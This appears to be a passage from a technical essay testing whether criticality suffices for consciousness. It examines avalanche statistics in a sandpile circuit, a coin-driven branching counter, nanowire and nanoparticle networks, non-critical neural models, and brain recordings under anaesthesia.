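A sandpile circuit doesn't need neurons or learning. With a threshold of four, a stable cell holds 0 to 3 grains, which takes two bits, so a 32 by 32 grid needs 2,048 bits between avalanches. During an avalanche, three bits per cell are enough if all unstable cells topple together, because no cell then exceeds seven grains. Stable cells have at most three grains, unstable cells have at most three left after losing four, and either can then receive at most four. The grid therefore needs at most 3,072 bits, or 384 bytes, about as much memory as a short paragraph of plain text.

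The other parts are simple too. Each cell needs a small adder with wires to its four neighbours. The circuit also needs a source of random 10-bit numbers, to choose which of the 1,024 cells gets the next grain, and a signal that holds the grain back until all toppling has stopped. Building the sandpile as a circuit instead of running it as a program also rules out the reply that its avalanches are only simulated, because physical cells would actually make each other topple.

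Zeraati, Priesemann and Levina (2020), in *Self-organization toward criticality by synaptic plasticity*, compare the number of grains in a cell of the sandpile model to the voltage of a neuron. In both systems, a small disturbance can start an avalanche of almost any size. They also point out that grains are conserved during toppling, unlike spikes in a network of neurons, and that the links of a sandpile are fixed, unlike synapses, which constantly change. A defender of the criticality theory could require changing synapses for consciousness, but then the 32-neuron chip would stop being conscious whenever the experimenters froze its synapses, even though its avalanches continued as before.

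The number of avalanche criteria the circuit meets depends on how strictly one reads them. Sizes follow a power law up to a cutoff that grows with the grid. For a 32 by 32 grid, the cutoff is about 120 topplings, interpolated from the cutoffs that Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld found on two grids. This gives a range much like the chip's. But their size exponent was about 1, so requiring 3/2 would exclude the original example of self-organized criticality. The relation between exponents is hard to use here because its denominator, τ − 1, is almost zero when the size exponent τ is near 1. Changing τ from 1.05 to 1.10 would halve the predicted growth exponent γ.

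The mismatch with 3/2 comes from the flat grid. *Learning and criticality in a self-organizing model of connectome growth* (2025) gives 3/2 as the value for high-dimensional sandpiles in which activity travels in one direction. In its own model, activity can return to the same site, and the value is 3/2 when each site is counted only once per avalanche. To get 3/2 from the circuit, a designer could wire each cell to four others chosen at random, with a few wires leading out so that grains can leave. Activity would then rarely return to the same cell.

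Dhar derives from the rules of the sandpile model that the mean avalanche grows without limit as the grid grows, so the sandpile's criticality does not depend on fitted curves. No recording from a chip or a brain can supply anything equivalent.

### A coin and a counter

A counter driven by a fair coin is even simpler. It tracks the number of unsettled events, the same count that gives the branching process its exponent of 3/2. Each toss settles one event. Tails gives the event no successors, so the count falls by one, while heads gives it two, so the count rises by one. The count starts at 1, and the size of the avalanche is the number of tosses it takes to reach zero. Each event has one successor on average, so m is exactly 1.

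An avalanche of size 1 is a single tails, with probability 1/2. Size 3 requires heads, tails, tails, with probability 1/8. Two sequences of five tosses first reach zero on the last toss (HTHTT and HHTTT), so size 5 has probability 2/32, or 1/16. Five sequences of seven tosses do so, which gives 5/128. Even sizes never occur. In general, the probability of size 2k + 1 is

C_k / 2^(2k+1), with C_k = (2k)! / (k! (k+1)!),

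where C_k is the number of suitable sequences. For large k, this is close to 1/(2√π · k^(3/2)), so the tail has exponent 3/2. About 27% of avalanches are larger than 7, 2.5% are larger than 1,000, and roughly one in 1,250 is larger than a million.

To measure durations, the device needs a second counter, which collects the successors while the first processes the current generation. The process is then an ordinary critical branching process, with the expected durations and burst shapes. Two 10-bit counters have 20 bits in total, and each can count to 1,023. If the device discards any successors beyond that, the size distribution has a cutoff on the order of a million events. Adding one bit to each counter roughly doubles the maximum count and quadruples the cutoff, which is finite-size scaling.

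The device also has a phase diagram. If the coin lands heads with probability p, then m = 2p. If the counters have no ceiling, the probability that an avalanche never ends is zero for p up to 1/2 and 2 − 1/p above that, so at p = 0.6 it is one third. The coin process therefore passes this more direct test as well as meeting all five criteria.

It does not matter that a fair coin is tuned to the critical point by hand, because the claim at issue is that being critical is enough for consciousness, however the system got there. A better objection is that the device has no interacting parts. Its events are only entries in a count, while a spike occurs in one neuron and acts on particular others. Requiring interacting parts seems reasonable, but this is a requirement about how a system is organized, and avalanche statistics cannot show whether a system meets it. The requirement also does not rule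 out the sandpile, whose cells interact.

Without this requirement, it is very unlikely that criticality is sufficient for consciousness in all systems. The device's criticality follows from arithmetic, so the claim can be no more probable than that a coin and two counters are conscious.

### Networks of nanoparticles and nanowires

Some devices show avalanches even though nobody designed their wiring. To make a nanoparticle network, experimenters deposit metal particles on a surface until a current just begins to flow between two electrodes, which puts the film at the boundary between insulating and conducting. Under a steady voltage, tiny junctions in the film switch on and off, and one switching event can trigger others. *Avalanches, criticality and correlations in self-organised nanoscale networks* (Mallinson, Shirai and colleagues, 2020) reports that the sizes and durations of the resulting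 avalanches follow power laws and that the exponents satisfy strict criteria for criticality.

Adejube, Steel and colleagues (2025), in *Report on Neural-like Criticality in Ag-based Nanoparticle Networks*, tested films of three materials at 3 volts. They used three methods to estimate γ, the exponent that describes how mean avalanche size grows with duration. The fourth column below is calculated from the published size and duration exponents.

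| Film | Size exponent | Duration exponent | γ from the exponents | γ measured directly | γ from shape collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver-gold alloy | 2.48 | 3.2 | 1.49 | 1.33 ± 0.08 | 1.4 ± 0.2 |
| Silver with zirconium nitride | 1.87 | 2.77 | 2.03 | 2.0 ± 0.04 | 1.9 ± 0.1 |
| Pure silver | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.69 | 1.5 ± 0.02 | 1.5 ± 0.05 |

Adejube and colleagues report agreement for all three films. The agreement is good for the film with zirconium nitride and rough for the alloy, but for pure silver the printed exponents give 1.69, well outside the error margins of the other two estimates. Conductance in the silver film often changed gradually, and the researchers counted every step above a threshold as a separate event, which may have distorted the distributions. The three films' size exponents differ widely, and none is 3/2. The review *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as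 Physical Learning Systems* (2025) finds that exponents in nanoparticle and nanowire networks generally deviate from those of known classes of critical systems, and interprets this as a hint of new behaviour. It could also mean that some of these networks are not critical in the usual sense.

Nanowire networks consist of silver wires scattered over an insulating surface. A polymer coat 1 to 2 nm thick separates the wires, so each crossing acts as a switch whose resistance depends on past current. In *Self-organized Criticality in Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks With Tunable and Local Dynamics*, Michieletti, Pilati and colleagues (2025) put such a network in a poorly conducting state and applied a steady 0.1 volts. They found exponents of 1.85 for avalanche size and 1.89 for duration, which give a γ of 1.04. Direct measurement gave 1.05, and shape collapse gave 1.09. Their estimate of m was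 0.9979. In a highly conducting state, the signal was mostly noise and gave no reliable power law.

These results are unusually complete, but two of the figures need careful interpretation. Units that fired independently at a constant rate would have a γ of 1, so a value of 1.05 is weak evidence that activity spreads. Shuffling the events did destroy their correlations over time, which shows that they were not independent. The value of m also depends on the width of the time bins. Michieletti and colleagues calculate it as e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the bin width and τ is a correlation time of 690 seconds, so m is close to 1 whenever the bins are much shorter than τ. Bins ten times as wide would have given an m of about 0.979.

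It is also unclear what kind of transition these networks are near. In *Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks* (2021), Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues simulated a network of 100 nanowires and 261 junctions alongside experiments on real ones. They found avalanches whose exponents satisfy the relation, but they also found that the network changes abruptly when the first conducting path forms between the electrodes. Other simulations they cite gave a continuous transition, as criticality requires, when the junctions could change their conductance by only a small factor. *Hysteresis, neural avalanches and critical behaviour near a first-order transition* (2019) cites an experiment on critical phenomena at an abrupt transition in another device, a lattice of glow lamps.

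*Matter & Mind Matter* (2022) urges researchers to specify which phase transition they mean, since avalanches in a brain may belong to a transition between unsynchronized and synchronized firing. A defender could fairly reply that a film about to conduct is critical in a different way from a cortex. This reply fails for the chip and the coin, because both fit the branching model that neuroscientists apply to the cortex.

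### A simulated network built for learning

Del Papa, Priesemann and Triesch (2017), in *Criticality meets learning*, looked for avalanches in a type of simulated network that earlier researchers had designed to learn sequences. The network has 200 excitatory and 40 inhibitory on-off units. On average, a tenth of the excitatory units are active at any time, so the network is almost never silent. Del Papa and colleagues therefore defined an avalanche as any period in which activity exceeded half its average.

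Avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.28 over about two orders of magnitude, and durations followed one with an exponent of 1.45 over about one order of magnitude. Both ranges were wider in larger networks. But these exponents imply a γ of 0.45/0.28, or 1.6, and the measured value was about 1.3, so the network does not satisfy the relation between exponents. The power laws remained when the experimenters switched off all learning after the network had settled. They disappeared when the noise was much weaker or much stronger, and when the network received the repeating sequences it was built to learn.

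Del Papa and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the network is critical, so it is a poor counterexample to a theory about criticality.

The table compares the devices. For the nanoparticle films and the nanowire network, it covers only the 2025 experiments.

| Device | Number of parts | Criteria passed | Criteria untested, failed or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS 2 prototype | 32 neurons, 1,024 synapses | Power law for sizes, with exponent near 3/2 | Main text has no test of durations, exponent relation or shape collapse; finite-size scaling only in software |
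| Sandpile circuit, 32 by 32 (a design, based on simulated grids) | 1,024 cells, 3,072 bits | Power law; growth of the cutoff with grid size | Size exponent about 1; exponent relation hard to apply; shape collapse untested in the original papers |
| Coin with two counters | 20 bits and a coin | All five, by calculation | None, but the device has no interacting parts |
| Silver-based nanoparticle films | Particles not counted | Power laws; shape collapse; exponent relation in two of three films | Size exponents differ from 3/2; relation fails for pure silver; finite-size scaling untested |
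| Silver nanowire network | Wires not counted; 16 electrodes | Power laws; exponent relation; shape collapse | Size exponent differs from 3/2; finite-size scaling untested on the device |
| Simulated learning network | 240 units | Power laws, over ranges that grow with network size | Exponents differ from 3/2 and 2; exponent relation fails; shape collapse untested |

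## Systems that pass the tests without being critical

The coin with two counters passes every avalanche criterion because it is critical. Other systems pass most of the criteria without being critical, and in several of them the units don't affect one another at all. These systems are not counterexamples to the claim that criticality suffices for consciousness, because they aren't critical. But they weaken any argument that starts from a machine's avalanche statistics, because such an argument also needs evidence that the machine is critical.

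### Noise passed through a threshold

In *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?*, Touboul and Destexhe (2010) examined the practice of inferring a power law from a straight line on logarithmic axes. They used recordings from eight pairs of electrodes in the cortex of awake cats. Each pair measured the local field potential, a voltage that sums the activity of many nearby neurons. Deep dips in this voltage tend to coincide with firing, so the researchers counted each dip as an event and grouped the events into avalanches. Avalanche sizes seemed to follow a power law when they counted only the deepest dips, but an exponential looked like a better fit when they lowered the threshold to include shallower ones.

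Upward peaks, which have no relation to firing, gave much the same result, and so did the dips after Touboul and Destexhe moved them to random times. In contrast, Klaus, Yu and Plenz had found that shuffling destroyed the power law in their recordings. The difference may arise because Touboul and Destexhe defined avalanche size as the summed depth of the dips, and their shuffling left the depth of each dip unchanged.

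They then analysed two kinds of artificial noise. Shot noise is a sum of small pulses that arrive at random times and fade. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is a random walk that is constantly pulled back towards its average. Nothing spreads in either process, yet the distributions of peak heights above a threshold were nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes. A threshold keeps only the tail of a distribution, and a short stretch of almost any smooth tail looks straight. The fitted exponents, between 10 and 48, were still large enough to identify the data as noise. An exponential e^(−λx) has a slope of −λx on these axes, so it becomes steeper as x increases.

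A better statistical test, the likelihood comparison, avoids this false positive. In the cat recordings, it favoured the exponential over the power law when avalanche size was the summed depth of the dips, but was inconclusive when size was the number of dips. For a simulated network known to organize itself to criticality, the same test clearly favoured the power law, even with no more avalanches than the cat recordings contained.

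### Bursts far from a transition

The next false positive passes those statistical tests. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe (2015; journal version 2017) simulated a standard model of the cortex devised by Nicolas Brunel. Its excitatory and inhibitory neurons have sparse random connections and receive random spikes from outside the network. At some settings, individual neurons fire irregularly while the network's overall activity stays steady. At others, the network fires in irregular bursts separated by silence. A burst ends when the spreading activity excites enough inhibitory neurons to silence the network.

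In the bursting state, a network of 1,000 neurons had a size exponent of 1.42 and a duration exponent of 2.11, both close to those of a critical branching process. Burst shapes collapsed onto one curve, and the cutoff increased with network size. The network failed only the test of the relation between exponents, under which mean size should have grown with duration to the power 2.64 rather than the measured 1.50.

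Two findings suggest that this network is not critical. Similar exponents appeared throughout the bursting range, including at settings far from its borders. The network also recovered from a disturbance within milliseconds, while a critical system recovers slowly. Recovery did slow down when the network was close to a border.

To find out what produced the statistics, Touboul and Destexhe removed the connections. They simulated 2,000 neurons that fired at random and independently, except that they shared a firing rate, which followed an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with negative values set to zero. The exponents were 1.47 and 1.9, and the avalanche shapes again collapsed onto a single curve.

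The duration exponent follows from a short calculation. Let x be the probability that the whole population is silent in one time bin. If x is constant, an avalanche of T bins needs a silent bin, T active ones and another silent one, which has probability x²(1 − x)^T. Durations then fall off exponentially. But the common rate drifts slowly, so a long recording mixes periods with different values of x. In a large population x is about e^(−a), where a is the expected number of spikes per bin. If all small values of the firing rate are about equally common, x takes each value with a frequency proportional to 1/x. The average over the recording is then proportional to

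∫₀¹ x(1 − x)^T dx = 1/((T + 1)(T + 2)).

For long avalanches this is close to 1/T², which has the critical exponent of 2, although nothing in the system is near a transition. Avalanches of 100 bins are 78 times rarer than avalanches of 10 bins, compared with 100 times rarer under an exact 1/T² law. A similar calculation, which has to be finished numerically, gives an exponent near 3/2 for avalanche size.

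Signals that pool many neurons are even less informative about criticality. Touboul and Destexhe computed the voltage that an electrode would record from a simulated network and found power laws with exponents near 3/2 whether the neurons fired in bursts, steadily, or independently at random.

### Hidden inputs shared by many neurons

The common rate in the unconnected population acts as a hidden input. It affects every neuron but does not appear in the recording. Priesemann and Shriki (2018), in *Can a time varying external drive give rise to apparent criticality*, showed that this input can be very crude. They let unconnected neurons fire at four successive rates, in the ratio 1:2:5:10, each held for about four minutes. Avalanche sizes and durations followed approximate power laws up to a cutoff of about 80 events. Shuffling the events destroyed these power laws because it spread the events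 evenly over the recording. A shuffling control therefore shows that events are related, but the relation may come from a shared input.

Pooling recordings can also produce a power law without criticality. Priesemann and Shriki combined 12 recording sessions from macaques. Avalanche sizes didn't follow a power law in any single session, but the pooled sizes followed one over more than two orders of magnitude, simply because overall firing rates differed between sessions.

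For a while, the relation between exponents seemed to distinguish these systems from critical ones. With the four rates, for example, mean size grew only in proportion to duration. But Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, acknowledges that his critics later got unconnected neurons to satisfy the relation too. In 2021 these critics tested both of their models, the bursting network and the unconnected neurons, with an analysis that other researchers had used to classify a wide range of neural recordings as critical. The analysis fits only avalanches up to a chosen cutoff, which can be as low as 15 to 25 bins, and both models satisfied the relation for a whole range of cutoffs. Experimenters can hardly avoid cutoffs because long avalanches are rare, but the theory concerns the tail of the distribution, where exponents can differ from those fitted to short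 avalanches.

Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2023), in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, got an even closer match. They simulated 1,024 neurons that had no connections to each other but all responded, with their own random weights, to the same five slowly varying hidden inputs. Five inputs that each varied over about 5,000 time steps produced the relation, but one such input did not. The population's activity depends on the combined strength of the inputs, which changes more slowly than any one of them. A single input also produced the relation when it varied slowly enough.

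| System | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Growth of size with duration, predicted | Growth, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process (theory) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bursting network | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.50 |
| Unconnected neurons, one shared rate | 1.47 | 1.9 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| Unconnected neurons, five hidden inputs | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

Requiring the exponents of a branching process, 3/2 and 2, would exclude the five-input model, but it would also exclude many living networks. According to Morrell and colleagues, recordings that satisfy the relation usually have a measured growth exponent between 1.1 and 1.3, which is the range their model produces. The model also doesn't need fine-tuning. In a smaller version with one very slow input, nearly every setting that produced avalanches roughly satisfied the relation. At some of those settings the model carried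 a lot of information about the hidden input, and at others very little, so passing the test didn't indicate good information processing.

Morrell and colleagues note that recording only some of the neurons systematically changes both exponents, as wider time bins do. These effects can give a non-critical system an exponent near 3/2 or move a critical system's exponent away from that value. Priesemann and Shriki recommend applying the recording's limits to any model before comparing the two.

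### Beggs's reply

John Beggs, one of the two discoverers of neuronal avalanches, answered two of the critics' objections in 2022. One was based on entropy, roughly the variety of firing patterns, which Touboul and Destexhe had measured in Brunel's model. Entropy was as high in the steady irregular state as in the bursting state, with no peak at the border between them. This seemed to contradict the idea that information processing is best near a transition.

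Beggs replied that variety is the wrong measure. The information that a response R carries about a stimulus S is the mutual information,

MI = H(R) − H(R|S),

where H(R) is the variety of responses overall and H(R|S) is the variety that remains when the stimulus is fixed. A very noisy network has a high H(R) but transmits little. In the critics' simulations, the random input from outside was as strong as all the excitation within the network. Beggs switched it off, activated one of eight different numbers of neurons, and counted how many were active a few steps later.

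Activity exploded when inhibition was weak, died at once when it was strong, and faded slowly when it was about three times as strong as excitation. Mutual information also peaked near that ratio, at 2.95 when extrapolated to large networks. In a network of 8,000 neurons, activity faded most slowly at a ratio of 2.99. Restoring the outside noise lowered the peak in mutual information.

This is good evidence that Brunel's model has a critical transition and transmits information best near it. It does not explain the critics' avalanches, which came from a network with an inhibition ratio of 5 and outside input. The two set-ups are not strictly comparable, but without outside input, a ratio of 5 is on the strongly damped side of Beggs's transition. The model apparently has a real critical point and can also produce critical-looking avalanches away from it.

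The critics also objected that something as simple as a coin can pass the tests. In Beggs's version, each head moves a marker up one step and each tail moves it down one, with negative stretches reflected upwards. An avalanche lasts from one return to zero until the next, and its size is the sum of the heights. Three heads followed by three tails give heights of 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the avalanche has duration 6 and size 9. In the version with two counters, the coin tosses instead run a branching process.

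Over two billion tosses, the size exponent was 1.32, the duration exponent 1.49 and the growth exponent 1.50. The relation held to within 3%, and the shapes collapsed onto a single curve. These values are expected because the return times of a random walk have an exponent of 3/2, and a walk of T steps typically reaches a height of about √T, so the area under it grows as T^(3/2). The relation then gives a size exponent of 4/3.

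Beggs accepts all of this, and allows that the coin might be critical in some sense, because the signatures vanish when it is biased. But he argues that brains differ from coins in three ways. First, drugs that block synapses disrupt the power laws in nervous tissue, so the signatures depend on interactions between neurons. Second, the tissue transmits information about stimuli, and does so best when its avalanches are closest to a power law. Third, brain signals have a long memory. Their Hurst exponent, which measures how fast a signal's spread grows with the length of the recording, is between 0.55 and 0.85 in human EEG, whereas the coin's is 0.5, which indicates no memory.

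In cultured tissue, the drug experiments are strong evidence against the unconnected models, because a culture has no outside world to supply a hidden input. They are weaker evidence in a living animal, where a drug may also block the synapses that carry a shared input. They also don't rule out the bursting network, because its bursts depend on connections too. On memory, Beggs notes that a plain critical branching process has no correlations that outlast its longest avalanche. Requiring a long memory would therefore select more brain-like systems but exclude some that are truly critical.

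Sipling and colleagues argue that a non-critical mechanism can meet all three of Beggs's requirements. Neurons use up resources, such as stores of chemical transmitter, that recover much more slowly than the neurons fire. The resource level therefore reflects recent activity, and this memory can link distant parts of the network. In one simulated sheet of tissue, power laws persisted as the timescale of the resources varied from about 25 to 82, a much wider range than a critical point should occupy.

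The case is suggestive but not proven. Sipling and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out the phase diagrams of such models analytically. They infer a broad phase partly because it seems a simpler explanation than an undiscovered critical point. To support their claim about information processing, they rely largely on the success of a computing method that uses memory in a similar way.

### Stricter tests

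Beggs combines his answers into a three-step procedure, the most complete set of tests among these proposals. An experimenter first checks that the system has, besides power laws, the exponent relation, some form of collapse, long-range correlations in time and a setting that can tune it away from its power laws. The experimenter then blocks the source of randomness that drives the system, and finally weakens or cuts the system's internal connections. If the signatures of criticality survive the second step but not the third, Beggs calls the criticality emergent, meaning that it comes from interactions among many parts.

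The statistical step rules out thresholded noise and the four shifting rates. Blocking the drive identifies the models with hidden inputs. No analysis of a recording can always do this because, as Priesemann and Shriki point out, a shared input could exactly imitate the activity of a critical network. They therefore also recommend experiments to test whether small, controlled disturbances set off avalanches with the predicted power law.

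The slow-resource mechanism might still pass, since it involves real interactions. Sipling and colleagues propose using a drug to slow the energy supply of cultured neurons, which should make their resources recover more slowly. The culture's power laws should then soon give way to exponentials if it is near a critical point, but persist if it is in a broad non-critical phase.

Other recent tests dispense with avalanches. Du, Liardi and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Information Metric as a model-free measure of proximity to criticality*, measure how much the probabilities of a system's states change when a parameter θ changes slightly:

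G(θ) = ∫ p(x|θ) (∂ ln p(x|θ)/∂θ)² dx.

G peaks at a critical point, where small changes have the largest effects. Experimenters rarely know a brain's true control parameter, so Du and colleagues also use the ratio of activity in one time step to activity in the previous step. G was always highest at a ratio of 1, and the peak was generally tallest and narrowest when the whole system was critical. In their spiking network, however, the peak barely changed above the critical point, so the peak distinguishes critical activity from subcritical activity better than from supercritical activity.

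The measure avoids the arbitrary choices involved in defining avalanches, but it needs a lot of data and a system whose statistics do not drift. A slowly changing hidden input could easily cause such drift. Du and colleagues demonstrated the measure on three models, including a bare branching process. All three have a transition, so the demonstrations show that the measure can find a critical point, but not how often it would wrongly find one in a system that has none.

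In *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*, Simões, Lombardi and colleagues (2025) fitted the least structured statistical model consistent with chosen averages of the data, then looked in the model for thermodynamic signs of a critical point. The signs appeared in models of critical neuronal cultures but not subcritical ones. They may not distinguish critical from supercritical activity, probably because the models leave out the order of events.

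A third approach repeatedly merges neurons into larger groups and checks whether the statistics keep their form. According to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), the merged activity should approach a bell curve away from a critical point and some other fixed shape at one. The review urges caution in inferring a critical point from such scaling. *Testing the critical brain hypothesis using a phenomelogical renormalization group* (2020) found that some of the scaling persisted up to 10% above the critical point. The hidden-input model can also pass this test, since Morrell and colleagues showed that unconnected neurons with about five or more hidden inputs reproduce the scaling seen in mice.

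### Testing machines

If passing the avalanche criteria were enough for consciousness, a population of unconnected neurons could be conscious because its input fluctuated slowly. Few defenders of a criticality theory would accept that, since the properties that attracted them to criticality depend on interactions, which these neurons lack. They should therefore treat the statistics only as evidence of criticality. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten machines with bursts of activity is critical, that all the critical ones pass, and that three in ten of the others pass too. A machine that passes then has only a 27% chance of being critical.

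Engineers can raise that figure more easily than neuroscientists because they can often record every unit, control the input exactly and cut any connection. On the 32-neuron chip, the signs of criticality weakened when more outside input left fewer connections between the neurons, which suggests that interactions between neurons produced the avalanches.

Stricter tests do not exclude the simple systems that really are critical. Beggs lists the atoms in a piece of iron as an example of emergent criticality. The sandpile circuit should also qualify, since each added grain is a small, controlled disturbance, and cutting the wires between cells would end the avalanches. The coin with two counters fails Beggs's procedure because it has no interacting parts. But it runs a critical branching process, so a measure like the one from Du and colleagues should classify it as critical.

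Better tests may therefore do little to help a defender of the claim that criticality suffices everywhere. The earlier limit of 6% on that claim's probability assumed a 1% chance that the chip is conscious and a 95% chance that it is critical. If the chip passed a stricter battery and the probability that it is critical rose to 99%, the limit would fall to 2%. If the chip failed, the iron would still limit the claim's probability to about 1%.

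## Avalanches in conscious and unconscious brain tissue

Theories that link criticality to consciousness rest mainly on brain recordings. Algom and colleagues cite studies in which cortical activity stays near a critical point while people are conscious and moves away from it in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and after severe brain injury. But some of the most detailed of these studies did not measure avalanches, and tissue that is almost certainly unconscious often produces avalanches that look critical.

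### Signs of criticality that fade with consciousness

In *Large-scale signatures of unconsciousness are consistent with a departure from critical dynamics*, Tagliazucchi, Chialvo and colleagues (2015) used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 20 volunteers awake, lightly sedated with the anaesthetic propofol, unconscious (here meaning unresponsive to spoken instructions) and during recovery. They then excluded eight who had moved their heads more than 3 mm.

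They looked for two signs of criticality other than avalanches. One was the long memory of a system near its critical point, which they measured with the Hurst exponent. The exponent was above 0.65 in the brain's grey matter and around 0.5, the value for a signal without memory, in a container of water scanned as a control. When the volunteers lost consciousness, it fell in the frontal cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, but it did not fall significantly under light sedation. This suggests that the change is linked to unconsciousness and not just to the presence of propofol, although a higher dose could also have effects of its own.

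The other sign was how well activity matched anatomy. Near a critical point, activity should eventually travel along most of the routes that the brain's wiring allows, so directly connected regions should tend to be active together. This match weakened in much the same regions during unconsciousness, and it was weakest in the volunteers with the lowest Hurst exponents. In an earlier experiment on anaesthetized primates, patterns that resembled the anatomy had instead become more common. Tagliazucchi and colleagues reply that the primate experiment used brief snapshots of the whole brain, while they averaged over a longer period and found the effect only in certain regions.

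Toker, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, measured a different boundary, the edge of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially, while in a stable or periodic one they don't. Nobody can restart a brain from almost the same state to see which happens, so they used a test that scores a recording from 0 for periodic activity to 1 for chaos. They first tried it on a computer model of the cortex, where they could measure chaos directly, and the test scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the direct measurements.

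Toker and colleagues then applied the test to slow cortical activity in several small groups. The activity became more chaotic in two macaques and three people with epilepsy under anaesthesia, and more periodic in three people during generalized seizures. In 16 volunteers, LSD slightly reduced chaos compared with a placebo, more so in those who reported a more intense experience. LSD also made the activity more varied. They therefore suspect that the waking brain is slightly on the chaotic side of the edge and that LSD moves it closer to the edge.

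To measure closeness to the edge, Toker and colleagues had to choose which score to treat as the edge. They tried 19 values between 0.05 and 0.95 on recordings from 12 subjects, two of them macaques. After they corrected for the number of attempts, only 0.85 separated conscious from unconscious recordings. With that value, four patients with traumatic brain injuries all moved closer to the edge as they recovered. This is encouraging, but a threshold chosen on so few subjects needs confirmation in others. Toker and colleagues also note that they classified these patients by behaviour, which cannot distinguish an unconscious patient from a conscious one who is unable to respond.

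A follow-up study, *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* (Toker, Müller and colleagues, 2024), included the thalamus. According to the review *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, the cortex and thalamus were near the edge of chaos during waking and moved away from it under anaesthesia and in seizures. Closeness to the edge also predicted how strongly information passed between frequencies of activity. The review adds that nobody has directly tested for criticality in thalamic recordings from patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness.

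Anaesthesia also lets experimenters produce something closer to a phase diagram, because they can raise the dose gradually and use it as a control parameter. *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* takes this approach. Gervais, Boucher and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework*, describe a similar result from 16 volunteers. Around the moment propofol made them unresponsive, their brain activity briefly became more correlated over long periods, then abruptly lost that correlation after a small increase in dose. This rise and collapse would be expected of a system passing through a critical point. But Gervais and colleagues warn that the usual measures of criticality cannot distinguish a gradual transition from an abrupt one.

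### Unconscious or only unresponsive

Most anaesthetics stop people from responding and from having experiences at the same time, so a change in brain activity could reflect either. Ketamine can separate the two, because people given a full anaesthetic dose are unresponsive but often report vivid dreams afterwards. *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness* (Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2024) analysed EEG recordings from 60 scalp electrodes in 15 healthy adults. Five received propofol, five xenon and five ketamine. All 15 became unresponsive, but only the ketamine group reported experiences when they woke.

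This study measured avalanches as well as closeness to the edge of chaos. An event was a peak or dip more than two standard deviations from the average, and events no more than 8 ms apart belonged to the same avalanche. Under propofol and xenon there were fewer avalanches and fewer large ones, even though the EEG waves were bigger. The branching parameter also fell, and the relation between exponents fit less well. Ketamine did not significantly change the branching parameter or the fit, though it shortened avalanches somewhat. Chaos increased under propofol and xenon but not under ketamine.

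This is probably the best evidence that criticality tracks consciousness rather than just responsiveness. The same measures also predicted how complex each person's brain response to a magnetic pulse would be. But there were only five people per drug. Xenon may cause unconsciousness by overexciting the brain, so Maschke and colleagues expected it to make the brain supercritical, but avalanches became subcritical. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that the pair correlation function, a measure of synchrony between brain regions, falls under anaesthesia.

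The simplest avalanche criterion, that sizes and durations follow a power law with a cutoff, did badly at separating conscious from unconscious recordings. Durations met it in every recording. Sizes met it in all 15 recordings under anaesthesia but in only 10 of the 15 waking ones. If the ketamine dreamers count as conscious, 15 of 20 conscious recordings passed, as did all 10 unconscious ones. Maschke and colleagues plausibly attribute the five failures to short recordings and the limited size of the system. Even so, a pass was slight evidence that the person was unconscious. The states differed in how far each person's measurements moved from their own waking values.

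The studies also disagree about the direction of the move away from criticality. Tagliazucchi and colleagues simulated activity spreading over a map of the brain's connections, where a region becomes active if the input from its active neighbours exceeds a threshold. The simulation best fit their propofol results when the threshold was so low that activity spread too easily and left many regions temporarily unable to respond. This state is supercritical, whereas the avalanches in Maschke and colleagues' recordings suggest a subcritical one. The two findings could be compatible if the brain is near several transitions at once, as Toker and colleagues think likely. But if any move away from any critical point counts as support for a theory, the theory is hard to refute.

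### Critical activity without consciousness

Living tissue can produce critical-looking avalanches without belonging to a conscious brain. *May the 4C's be with you*, a review of methods for measuring complexity in the brain, lists mature cultures and fresh slices of rat cortex among the first tissues in which researchers found them, before awake monkeys and humans. Beggs and Plenz's cultures matched a critical branching process in size exponent and, roughly, in branching parameter. Such a culture has no senses or body, and few people would call it conscious. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* adds leeches, turtles and zebrafish to the list of animals with signs of criticality. A leech is a poor counterexample because it is much harder to say whether it is conscious.

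Cultured brain tissue is evidence against the claim that everything critical is conscious. A narrower claim is that criticality is enough for consciousness in a brain already capable of it. Cultures don't test this claim, because nobody thinks they have that capability. Anaesthetized animals do, because they were conscious before the anaesthetic. The table gives results from animal studies of avalanches reviewed by Gervais and colleagues.

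| Animals | Anaesthetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mice | Pentobarbital | No scale-free activity under the drug; it gradually returned as the mice recovered |
| 12 rats | Desflurane | Power law with exponent 3/2 under deep anaesthesia; activity departed from it as the rats recovered |
| 4 cats and 1 monkey | Isoflurane | Power law in the visual cortex both awake and anaesthetized |
| 1 monkey | Propofol or ketamine | Propofol made avalanches much smaller and shorter; ketamine changed little |
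| 3 rats, 3 cats and 2 monkeys | A different drug or mixture for each species | Slightly subcritical when awake; anaesthetized rats could be subcritical or supercritical |

The results from the mice and the monkey given propofol or ketamine support a link with consciousness. In the rats given desflurane, avalanches had the textbook exponent under deep anaesthesia and lost it as the rats woke, the reverse of what a criticality theory predicts. A defender of the theory could suggest that these rats were dreaming, as people do on ketamine, but would then need an independent sign of dreaming in rats.

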